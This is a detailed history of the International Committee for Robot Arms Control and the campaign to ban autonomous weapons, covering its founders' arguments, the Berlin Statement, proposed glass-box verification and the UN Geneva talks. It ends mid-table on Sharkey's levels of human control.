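# The International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the campaign against autonomous weapons

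## The founders and their first proposals, 2007 to 2010

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a small non-governmental organisation that seeks international limits on robot weapons. Four researchers founded it in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. Its members, mostly academics, have since made their case to the public, military audiences and diplomats at the United Nations.

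An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets from sensor data and attacks them without further human intervention. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while campaigners say "killer robots". Remotely operated weapons, which include most armed drones, have a human operator who chooses and attacks the target from a distance. The founders called these weapons "tele-operated" or "man in the loop" in their early texts. Noel Sharkey, one of the founders, complained to Gibson (2010), in *Humans versus robots*, that the public had no idea whether a person controlled machines such as South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot.

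Two bodies of rules are relevant to autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and its principle of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In arms control, states agree to limit or give up a type of weapon, usually in peacetime, and often to let others check that they have done so.

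States have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 128 states with separate protocols for particular weapons. The parties decide at an annual meeting in Geneva whether to keep studying a subject, as the Arms Control Association reported of autonomous weapons in 2014. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block what the rest want. Phys.org's *Group: US, Russia block consensus at 'killer robots' meeting* (2018) reported that campaigners blamed the United States and Russia for blocking agreement at a meeting in August 2018, although most countries wanted humans to stay in control of lethal machines.

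### Four researchers and a meeting in Sheffield

Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had spent about fifteen years working on robots that learn when he turned to the ethics of their uses in 2005. The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* dates the start of his press campaign to an opinion piece in *The Guardian* in August 2007. In an early newsletter article, Sharkey warned that robot weapons would arrive piecemeal and leave the world "sleepwalking into an unprecedented ethical and moral minefield". His particular contribution was to doubt, on technical grounds, that machines could meet the duties of distinction and proportionality at all.

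Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, had worked on disarmament for 25 years, partly on sensors for checking that states comply with treaties. He came to military robots through studies of microsystems and nanotechnology. The other two founders were the philosophers Robert Sparrow, of Monash University near Melbourne, and Peter Asaro, then at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Asaro later argued that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity.

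Autonomous weapons had appeared in the American forces' planning documents since the early 2000s, but no governments were discussing the consequences with one another. ICRAC's founders found one another through their published work. Sparrow (2009), *Predators or Plowshares*, cites papers by both Asaro and Sharkey, and chapters by Altmann and Asaro appear in Capurro and Nagenborg's *Ethics and Robotics* (2009). According to the founders' own account in Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), *Armed military robots*, they read each other's papers, discovered shared worries about military plans for armed uncrewed systems, and met in Sheffield, one of them electronically. The meeting lasted two days and ended with the founding of ICRAC, according to Moral Machines' *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry* (2009).

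### Who answers for a robot's war crime?

The most developed philosophical argument the founders brought with them was Sparrow's, in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing malfunctioned and the orders were clear. The machine acted for reasons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or to frighten the troops looking on. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the machine does it.

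Sparrow holds that a war is not fought justly unless someone is answerable for the killing. Killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin and leaves their families with no account of who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because prosecutors can do nothing about war crimes that have no identifiable culprit. A weapon breaches this condition if its nature makes it typically impossible to find a responsible person. An occasional untraceable death is not a breach, because accidents happen in every war.

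The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. Sparrow puts more weight on the fact that a system that learns from experience will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

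That suggests holding the commander responsible, and the main objection to Sparrow's argument is that commanders already answer for weapons whose effects they cannot fully predict. An artillery officer who gives the order to fire knows that some shells will land off target, accepts that risk, and is responsible for the people they kill. Armed forces prefer to treat their existing autonomous weapons in the same way, and Sparrow accepts this as long as "autonomous" means only "not wholly predictable". He argues that the word must mean more for future weapons, because otherwise a more autonomous weapon would simply be a less reliable one, whereas the military expects smart weapons to hit the intended target more often than dumb ones. The new weapons would differ in being able to choose targets, a choice that their orders influence but do not determine. In his view, it becomes less fair to punish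 an officer for that choice as the machine gains more control over it.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we could hold a robot responsible only if we could punish it, and that we could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had wronged it if we found it innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this standard. One that did would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would still mean the death of a person. Sparrow compares the robots he expects with child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to bear the blame. An army that uses such robots must either wrong the victims by holding nobody responsible for their deaths or wrong its officers by punishing them for acts they could not control.

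Sparrow grants that having a human operator approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects this safeguard to erode because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, enemies will jam the radio links, and the first country to do without operators will push the others to follow.

Sparrow's argument depends most on its reply to the artillery objection, which is also its weakest part. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which a machine "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious". Schieman rejects the mystery in *The Soldier's Share*, arguing that an autonomous weapon functions as a tool and deserves neither praise nor blame, and that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to say who is at fault when it kills wrongly. Others have disputed the last step of the argument, as The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* does in its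 title.

Sparrow was writing about robots with something like beliefs and desires, which they revise as they learn, and he says outright that fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical question. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system includes much simpler devices, for which the argument needs a different basis. Asaro offered one in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). He argued that operators cannot know everything such a system will do, so a court cannot convict them of crimes they did not foresee, and their government can plausibly deny having intended any. This version does not require machines to have free will. But the comparison with the artillery officer applies again, since one could blame a commander for launching a weapon without knowing what it would attack. Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and respect* (2016),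 where he also discussed the ethical case for autonomous targeting.

### Altmann's preventive arms control

Altmann was concerned with dangers that arise well before any war crime. Preventive arms control means limiting a weapon before it is widely deployed, based on an assessment of its likely dangers. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, draws the idea from the Cold War. The hydrogen bomb, the long-range ballistic missile and the missile with several warheads each made the military situation more dangerous, and once states had deployed them, they found it very hard to agree to reduce them. Altmann therefore argues that researchers should analyse a technology and its military uses in advance, judge both by a set of criteria, then devise limits and ways of verifying them.

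There are ten criteria in three groups. The table lists them alongside Altmann's findings on armed uncrewed vehicles, from the 2005 study and a later interview, *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* (2010).

| Group | A new weapon should not… | Altmann's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control and law | endanger arms-control treaties; breach humanitarian law; serve as a weapon of mass destruction | Vehicles that fit no treaty definition could undermine the limits on conventional forces in Europe; new nuclear carriers could undermine nuclear treaties. Autonomous attack would break humanitarian law until machines judge about as well as people. |
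| Stability | destabilise the military situation; set off an arms race; spread to further countries or groups | Autonomous systems facing each other at close range would create pressure to strike fast, so a misread movement or a technical fault could start a war. Rivals, and even allies, would hurry to catch up with the first country to field them. |
| People and society | endanger humans, the environment, political systems or infrastructure | Machines on routine patrol could cause accidents in peacetime. Terrorists could use very small armed robots against individuals. |

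Altmann also doubted in 2010 that remotely operated weapons complied with the law, given the civilian deaths from American and British drone attacks in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. He granted that a weapon on a drone already watching the scene might allow more precise attacks. But a drone can only shoot, while soldiers on the spot can check identities, search for weapons and take people into custody.

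Altmann thought that the humanitarian law requirements of distinction and proportionality should in principle exclude autonomous attacks for one to two decades, because artificial intelligence would not match human judgement in that time. He still wanted an explicit legal rule that a human being make every decision to release a weapon, because he expected military and political pressure to bring autonomous weapons into use too early.

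This reasoning holds only for a limited time. Counted from 2010, Altmann's one to two decades end between 2020 and 2030, and he admitted that if robots ever consistently did better than humans, one could argue that the law and ethics of war require replacing the humans. He answered that machines at that level would bring dangers far beyond war, perhaps existential ones, which might justify prohibiting their development altogether. Better robots would weaken the stability criteria less, because two fleets of accurate, lawful machines could still set off an unintended war.

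### The mission statement and the Berlin Statement

At Sheffield, the four founders issued a short mission statement, which ICRAC has printed in full. In it, they call on the international community to "urgently commence a discussion" about arms control for military robots, but do not demand a ban. They name five things that the discussion should consider.

The first item is the potential of these weapons to lower the threshold of armed conflict. Sparrow had given two reasons for this concern a few months earlier: governments may go to war more readily when machines run the risks, and armed drones or submarines loitering just outside a country's borders would leave that country very little time to tell an attack from a false alarm. The second item is a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems. It includes the text's only sentence of moral principle, "machines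 should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

Third, the founders propose to limit the range and armament of remotely operated weapons and to keep states from deploying them in postures that threaten others. This too follows Sparrow, who wanted to restrict range and mission length or, failing that, to keep armed uncrewed systems a set distance from other countries' territory in peacetime. The list ends with bans on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons and on robot space weapons. Space mattered to Altmann because, as his 2005 study explains, small satellites could knock out the early-warning and communication satellites on which the command of nuclear forces depends.

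Sparrow said at the time that these proposals would be hard to police. Two weapons with the same engines, sensors and armament may have very different abilities because their software differs, and engineers can improve that software in simulation, where inspectors can't see it. Much of the underlying research is civilian. The United States, far ahead in the technology, had little reason to negotiate. Sparrow argued that the difficulty of verification was a reason to start early.

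Altmann reported in 2010 that few governments had responded to ICRAC's founding, but that conference organisers, including military ones, kept inviting its members to speak. Journalists were interested, though some coverage was critical. The robotics blog BotJunkie called the committee "Well Intentioned But Kinda Ridiculous" in a piece that ICRAC lists in its archive, and Sharkey wrote a reply.

A year after Sheffield, the founders gathered a larger group in Berlin for a workshop that produced the Berlin Statement. The participants included artificial intelligence researchers, arms control specialists, human rights advocates and government officials, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Sauer (2011). The founders' editorial dates the workshop to September 2010. *Arms Control for Robots*, a page by Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, the German peace research foundation that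 helped to fund the workshop, gives 20 to 22 September. ICRAC's site dates the endorsement of the statement to October, but this appears to be an error because Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010) included extracts on 25 September.

The signatories of the Berlin text go beyond calling for discussion and declare an urgent need for an arms control regime. They say it should prohibit all further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous weapons, the arming of new kinds of robotic systems with nuclear weapons, and robotic space weapons. The nuclear clause is narrower than the one in the mission statement because it applies only to "new kinds" of systems and not to existing carriers.

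The signatories wanted restrictions on remotely operated weapons rather than a ban. They called for caps on armed vehicles' range, payload and time in operation, and on the number of each class a state could field. They also wanted restrictions on armed systems below a minimum size. These demands concerned drones already flying over Afghanistan and Pakistan, and they made the Berlin programme much broader than that of the coalition ICRAC helped to form in 2012, which set out to ban fully autonomous weapons.

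The Berlin statement makes Sparrow's condition a rule. Under the statement, machines may not decide on the use of force, and at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision. The rule covers decisions to kill, injure or incapacitate people, as well as decisions to start a battle or a war.

In a note, the drafters allow that a future treaty might exempt weapons and security systems in which automation "has long been customary", or cases where there is a compelling need for automation to protect human life from immediate threats. Missile defences are the obvious candidates; Asaro said in 2020 that campaigners were not trying to ban those, because they shoot at missiles and not at people. But the wording is loose, and a government could interpret "immediate threats" very broadly. The drafters seem to have seen the danger, as they add that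 the world should reject any claim that robots must be free to use violence on their own to defend themselves and prevail over opponents. They would welcome the rule making armed robots less effective, particularly against each other.

A majority of the participants voted for the statement, and 21 people signed it, including the four founders. Others disagreed with details of the text or with its ethics, policy and political strategy, and some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for.

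Several of those who came to Berlin joined the committee, which had 26 members by 2013. It now lists 38, mostly university researchers in fields from computer science to law, with a few campaigners from other organisations. Sparrow remains a member. A small group of officers runs the committee. Asaro, now at The New School in New York, is the chair and Sharkey the emeritus chair. The three vice-chairs are Altmann, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who signed the Berlin Statement. Two secretaries look after membership and computing, and three members liaise with the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

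## From a committee of academics to an international campaign, 2010 to 2013

After the Berlin workshop, ICRAC had a programme but no way to press governments to adopt it. In 2013 Sharkey told fellow campaigners that years of writing papers and talking to journalists had mostly felt "like shouting down a wind tunnel" (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). By then some of the best-known disarmament organisations had taken up the issue, though with far fewer demands.

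### The large organisations arrive

Altmann and colleagues recall that Richard Moyes was the first experienced campaigner to approach the committee. Moyes had co-chaired the coalition against cluster munitions and was later a managing partner of Article 36, a British organisation that works against weapons causing unacceptable harm. He shared many of ICRAC's concerns and discussed them with other groups. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC to ask how autonomous weapons related to international humanitarian law, and the next month Article 36 publicly called for a ban.

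On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The organisations included ICRAC, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, an association that works to eliminate weapons of mass destruction.

A month later Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first in-depth report on these weapons by a non-governmental organisation. The report distinguished weapons with a human "in the loop", "on the loop" (supervising) and "out of the loop", and concentrated on full autonomy. Its main argument was that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from an attacker, because it could not understand a person's intentions.

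Within days the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first explicit government policy on autonomy in weapons. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners disagreed about what it meant. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch read it as cautious, with a commitment not to acquire fully autonomous weapons in the near future, although senior officials could override it. Gubrud (2013), a member of ICRAC, saw an intention to develop, acquire and use them. Gubrud's reading is closer to the text, which sets up an approval procedure and prohibits nothing permanently. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the human-judgment requirement, but a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped it, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous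 Killing* (2026).

The campaign went public in London on 23 April 2013, a day after about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations had met to plan it. A steering committee of nine organisations ran it, with Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as coordinator. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Mines Action Canada and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan were also members. Several of the nine had helped to win the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

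ICRAC brought to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots people who could explain what sensors and software were able to do, and who had been writing about robot weapons for years. In its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the campaign offered journalists Sharkey on the technology, Altmann on German policy, and Asaro, who had worked on neural networks and robot vision. Sharkey used the launch to argue that an adaptive enemy could hack, jam or fool such weapons, which would make using them a military error as well as a moral one.

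The committee also recruited more than 270 computer scientists, engineers, roboticists and other experts from 37 countries to sign the Scientists' Call, which it published in October 2013. The signatories asked for a ban on developing and deploying weapons that decide autonomously to apply violent force. They saw no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge proportionality, or that they would be able to in the foreseeable future. The call concludes that "decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines."

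In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the artificial intelligence researcher Stuart Russell recalls being confused when Human Rights Watch asked him to support the campaign. He first suggested a professional code of conduct for computer scientists.

### Why the established groups waited

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was studying ICRAC's cause while it was still unsuccessful. The abstract of her 2011 article, as given in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, lists autonomous weapons and depleted uranium as problems that campaigners had neglected, unlike landmines and blinding lasers. She argued that a few highly connected organisations largely decide which weapons get a campaign.

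The book that followed, Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014), rests on a broader study. She used surveys and advocacy groups' websites to establish which issues were on the agenda, and focus groups with practitioners to learn what they preferred. She also followed three young campaigns as they looked for backing: one against autonomous weapons, one for amends to civilians harmed in lawful attacks, and one against infant male circumcision. Carpenter concluded that organisations judge an issue by its ties to their other issues, to the people promoting it and to the groups they work with, and that its merit does not determine whether it survives.

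When Carpenter asked about autonomous weapons in 2009, staff at leading disarmament organisations replied that civilians faced worse threats and that nobody had deployed these weapons. She recounts on the blog Duck of Minerva that one told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation had the subject formally on its agenda. That September, the president of the Red Cross, Jakob Kellenberger, raised the ethical issues in a speech. *Losing Humanity* appeared in 2012, and by mid-May 2013 the campaign had 29 member organisations.

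This sequence is good evidence for Carpenter's account of why smaller groups joined, especially as she had published the theory before Human Rights Watch acted, but weaker evidence on why Human Rights Watch changed its mind. A reader of the blog suggested two simpler causes: the public had become aware of drone strikes, and the end of the cluster-munitions campaign had freed people to work on something else. Carpenter agreed that such factors matter, but thought they often work through the links organisations see between issues. The reviewer in E-International Relations' *Review* wanted to know more about the gatekeepers' own interests, and about events that push an issue onto the agenda without the usual advantages.

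### A single demand

The coalition asked for a treaty, backed by national laws, to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. This was one item from ICRAC's programme. The coalition left out the programme's proposed limits on remotely operated drones and its proposed bans on nuclear-armed robots and robotic space weapons.

Drones were the most awkward omission because they were already killing people, but several governments had come to rely on them, and a human operator still chose their targets. Goose told the London meeting that the campaign was "beyond drones". He expected the moral argument to succeed, since people who learned that no human would be involved tended to react with disbelief. He also had a precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states had agreed before armies deployed the weapons. No army would have to give up equipment under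 a ban on weapons that nobody yet had. The proposed ban was also one sentence long, and it suited organisations that already focused on civilians and the laws of war. Including satellites and nuclear carriers would have brought in other treaties and experts.

Some ICRAC members still wanted broader restrictions. Altmann argued in 2013 that even the leading military powers might gain from a complete ban on new armed uncrewed vehicles if they took a long enough view, but he conceded that they were unlikely to accept one soon. Gubrud, commenting on *Losing Humanity* at the blog Duck of Minerva, wanted a convention that restricted drones too. He also thought that resting the case on civilian deaths would leave the movement stuck in disputes about the limits of artificial intelligence, because robots might come to distinguish civilians well enough, or armies might use them only where few civilians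 were present. He preferred to argue that robotic warfare threatens humanity as a whole and that people have a right not to be killed on a machine's decision.

Compliance with the narrower ban would also be harder to verify. Inspectors could fairly easily check a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, since most of them have no room for a crew. Under a treaty that permitted remotely operated weapons but forbade autonomous ones, inspectors would face the problem Sparrow had raised in 2009, that the difference may lie only in the software.

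### Could anyone check a ban?

In 2013, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman objected to a treaty mainly because they expected engineers to automate weapons gradually, one function after another, leaving no obvious place to draw a line. They also thought states would struggle to tell whether a rival had crossed it. They feared that a ban would rule out weapons that might one day harm fewer civilians, and preferred to adapt the existing laws of war. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen shared some of these doubts, even though they wanted humans to make every decision to start using lethal force. They thought autonomy was so hard to define and verify that the US president should begin with an executive order limiting American weapons.

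ICRAC replied with a working paper, which Sauer (2013) announced on 31 May in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) first point out that states regularly respect some bans without inspections, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. They propose defining a system as autonomous if it finds, selects or attacks targets independently of human action, with exceptions for simple devices such as mines and heat-seeking missiles. Defences against incoming missiles and shells would also be allowed if they protected places or vehicles with people in them and were supervised by humans, but no machine could attack human targets autonomously.

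They concede that inspectors could hardly ever prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous mode. They propose checking after an attack that a human commanded it. Both the operator's console and the weapon would carry a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open for anyone to examine. A treaty organisation would inspect the boxes periodically.

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it |
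|---|---|---|
| Engagement record | The video and data shown to the operator, film of the operator's hands and console, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander | The state |
| Use-of-force identifier | A "hash" of that record and the time of the command | Both glass boxes; the treaty organisation after its next inspection |
| Weapon record | The time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data | The weapon's glass box; the state keeps the underlying data |

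A hash is a short code computed from a whole file. If anyone later changes even one bit of the file, the code no longer matches. The treaty organisation can therefore hold the hash without seeing the file's contents, and a thief who stole its database would get only unreadable codes.

Suppose a remotely operated drone destroys a lorry, and the victims' government alleges that the machine chose the target itself. If the attack was lawful, the operator and commander first unlocked the console with their personal keys, then the operator selected the lorry on the screen and gave the order to fire at, say, 12:00:00. The console's glass box sealed the record and sent the identifier to the drone, whose own box logged a missile launch at 12:00:02.

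Months later the treaty organisation decides that the evidence justifies an inquiry, and asks the state for its record of the attack. Inspectors compute the record's hash and compare it with the one they hold. A match shows that nobody has edited the record since the attack. The recorded times show that the command came before the launch and so could have caused it, and the identifier on board shows that this drone was in contact with this console. If the drone had fired on its own, its box would normally show a launch with no command before it.

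The scheme would miss a drone the state had never registered. It would also miss an autonomous mode that stayed off until a war began, although Gubrud and Altmann expected large-scale testing of such weapons to be hard to hide. A hash protects a record only after it is sealed, so a state could feed false video into the console during the attack and still get a valid seal.

The most serious gap is that the scheme can't verify the operator's judgement. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire if the information is too poor. Film of a hand on the controls can't show whether the operator weighed the evidence or merely accepted the computer's suggestion. The scheme can produce good evidence that someone gave an order, but not that they exercised human control in the full sense its designers intended.

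The paper attracted little attention. When diplomats at the first UN meeting in 2014 began to ask about verification, Gubrud and Altmann granted in a post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud 2014), that checking a ban on autonomous weapons "as such" might be impractical. They still wanted the ban, but suggested that states verify human control of each attack, possibly with random checks.

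### The wrong model?

One of the sharpest critiques of the campaign's strategy came from within ICRAC. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, supported a ban, but *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) argued that the campaign had copied its methods from successful campaigns against quite different weapons. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs, and opponents of blinding lasers could appeal to a fear that everyone understands. Autonomy leaves no characteristic wound, and it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so campaigners have no distinct object to stigmatise.

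Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. Campaigners should put human dignity ahead of the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might refute that claim. They should ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. They should also press for majority voting in the CCW rather than leave the forum, since only 30 of its parties then supported a ban and no influential state had taken the lead, as Canada had on landmines.

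The first criticism is partly unfair. Goose had put morality first at the London meeting, and the launch statement opens with Jody Williams, the Nobel laureate who led the landmine campaign, saying that letting machines decide on life and death crosses "a fundamental moral line". The criticism is fairer when applied to *Losing Humanity*, and Gubrud had already made it on the day that report came out. The case for a duty of human control is the strongest of the three, because such a duty avoids much of the argument over definitions and inspectors could at least partly check compliance. Majority voting would have achieved less, since a state that lost the vote could still refuse to join the resulting protocol.

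*When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) argued that the campaign's science-fiction imagery made its demands easy to dismiss. Sharkey had tried to prevent this at the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, when he told reporters that killer robots were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots".

The campaign had already accepted part of the advice. As Rosert and Sauer acknowledge, its 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty included a positive duty of human control, and it later moved to a two-tier demand. But its leading members held to the older model on where to negotiate. *An Agenda for Action* (2022), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, urged governments to take the negotiations out of the CCW, as Canada had done with landmines.

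## ICRAC's case at the Geneva talks, 2014 to 2019

Governments held their first international meeting devoted to autonomous weapons in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, under the CCW. Delegates came from 87 countries. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), no country defended the weapons vigorously, although the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their possible advantages.

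The organisers invited Sharkey to debate the technology and Asaro to speak on ethics. ICRAC members also made statements every day and took part in three lunchtime side events. Two days after the meeting closed, Sharkey announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014) that the committee had achieved the first part of its founding aim, an international discussion. This was true, but his post quoted only two of the five subjects the founders had wanted states to discuss. The campaign had already dropped the other three, and they were not on the agenda in Geneva.

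Two more informal meetings followed, and in 2017 the talks moved to a Group of Governmental Experts, a more formal CCW body. ICRAC's arguments over these years concerned the law of war, human dignity, human control and the danger of accidental escalation. Progress in artificial intelligence could weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

### Obeying the law of war

Sharkey's opponent in 2014 was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology with whom he had argued for years. Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain". He argued that frightened or vengeful soldiers commit atrocities, while a robot has no emotions and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that stores the laws of war as constraints and blocks any action that would break them.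 He supported a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until they could comply with the law, but he thought a ban premature.

Sharkey replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants. He thought proportionality was even harder for a machine to judge, because no formula exists for weighing a military advantage against civilian deaths, and the law leaves that judgement to an experienced commander. He also accused Arkin of imagining a single country using the weapons in limited circumstances. In practice, he said, they would spread, encounter one another and face enemies who learned how to fool them.

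Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, had already explained why distinction involves more than recognising a uniform. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Someone who fires a rifle in self-defence against unlawful violence does not meet the last condition, so a machine would have to work out why a person is shooting. Arkin's governor does not remove this difficulty, because it can block an unlawful attack only if the system has already classified the person correctly.

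But engineers may solve problems of classification. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, told the 2014 meeting that one could assume computers would some day distinguish civilians from combatants. Israel's delegation called it "unfounded" to say that machines could never reach certain capabilities. Progress in AI since then has strengthened this objection. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could consider contradictory perspectives and draw insight from them, a claim that is hard to maintain about today's language models.

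In a technical statement to UN General Assembly consultations in May 2025, ICRAC shifted its emphasis from what machines cannot recognise to what engineers cannot establish about them. It argued that the tools for verifying and validating such systems do not yet exist, and that good, current training data are hard to get from a war zone. The systems also need frequent updates, and each substantial update may break something that worked before, so testing has to start again. Generative models also produce false outputs that look like accurate ones, and developers can manage this problem but not eliminate it.

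Better AI could overturn much of this. How well a weapon can recognise combatants is an empirical question, and recognition is already easier in some places than others. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) contrasts a crowded city, where one might never trust such a weapon to pick out combatants, with the defence of a ship against attacking aircraft. Reliability is also a matter of degree, and the fair comparison is with soldiers, who make mistakes too. The problem of an adaptive enemy will last longer, because tests against known tactics show little about how a weapon will perform against new ones. A computer might come to predict civilian deaths better than any officer, but no prediction can settle how many deaths would be proportionate to the military value of destroying a bridge.

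Arkin's case also has a gap, because the operator of a remotely operated weapon is in no danger either and can also wait. To show that autonomy itself would save civilians, Arkin would need machines that judge better than a calm remote operator, or situations in which jamming or speed makes remote operation impossible.

### The value of a life

In the same 2012 paper, Asaro distinguishes whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably from whether it should. He compares killing in war with a trial. Due process, as he understands it, gives people a right to have other people consider their case, question whether the rule fits it, and hear an appeal to human understanding. Replacing the judge with a program would take away that right even if the program made fewer errors. In his view, the law of war likewise requires combatants to think about the lives their actions may take,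 and does not prescribe a calculation that software could do for them. He concludes that a treaty should require an informed and considered human decision about those lives in every use of force.

Asaro developed the point in the ethics statement he delivered for ICRAC in May 2025. He argued that people understand the value of a life by living one, and that any number a programmer assigns to it is arbitrary. Training an algorithm to learn such values from data would, he said, only abdicate responsibility for them. He concluded that a life lost to an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

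The difficulty is that ordinary weapons already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gun crew shelling a hillside knows nothing about the particular soldiers on it. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* goes further and asks whether precise autonomous weapons might even be preferable on grounds of dignity, because imprecise weapons have left so many people to die slowly and in misery.

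Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reply in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a working paper for ICRAC, that a person under attack from a machine cannot, even in principle, appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side. This argument is persuasive for a soldier at close range, whom an enemy might decide to spare, but much less so for one under long-range bombardment. Sparrow conceded in 2016 that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes maintained, though he still thought it strong enough to justify a ban. The argument about appealing to humanity does give a reason against autonomous killing that no improvement in accuracy would remove. But neither it nor Asaro's comparison with a trial settles whether that reason would still prevail if the weapons killed far fewer civilians.

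In 2025 Asaro also said he would let regulated weapons attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military installations, as long as humans could safely supervise the weapons. He would not let them directly attack people, or civilian objects that an army has put to military use. He argued that when a tank is attacked, its crew may die but the attacker's aim is to remove a threat, whereas a machine built to hunt people makes killing them a goal in itself.

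Suppose an autonomous weapon finds a tank with a crew of three and, nearby, three soldiers carrying an anti-tank missile. The two groups are equally dangerous, and the programmer who lists both as targets wants to end that danger. Killing the soldiers serves no purpose if they have decided to give up, but neither does killing a crew that is about to climb out and surrender. Nobody has considered the lives of either group. Both attacks would be wrong by Asaro's principle of 2012, so the distinction he drew in 2025 is a real concession.

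The line between targeting objects and targeting people is easier to defend on practical grounds. A tank is recognisable whoever is inside, and civilians seldom drive one. But whether a person is a lawful target may depend on what they are doing, which a weapon has to infer by comparing sensor data with a stored profile. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, but stresses that this would not be enough by itself. The rule makes good sense as a safeguard against error, although this defence again depends on machines remaining bad at judging people. Asaro has a further reason that would hold even if machines improved. He argues that if armies may let machines target soldiers without a human moral judgement, the practice becomes easier to accept outside war.

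### Five levels of human control

Delegates at the 2014 talks found the most common ground in the phrase "meaningful human control", which the organisation Article 36 had introduced a year earlier, though they did not agree on what it meant. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Arms Control Association that the idea had attracted a lot of interest, while an American official thought it "premature" to say where the talks were leading.

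In his debate with Arkin, Sharkey had proposed classifying weapons by how much control a person has instead of by how autonomous the machine is. He set out five levels of control and judged each in a paper for the 2018 talks, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018). The table applies the levels to an imaginary drone circling over a road that an enemy uses to move rocket launchers.

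| Level | What happens with the drone | Sharkey's verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator watches the road, finds a launcher, considers who is nearby and fires | The ideal |
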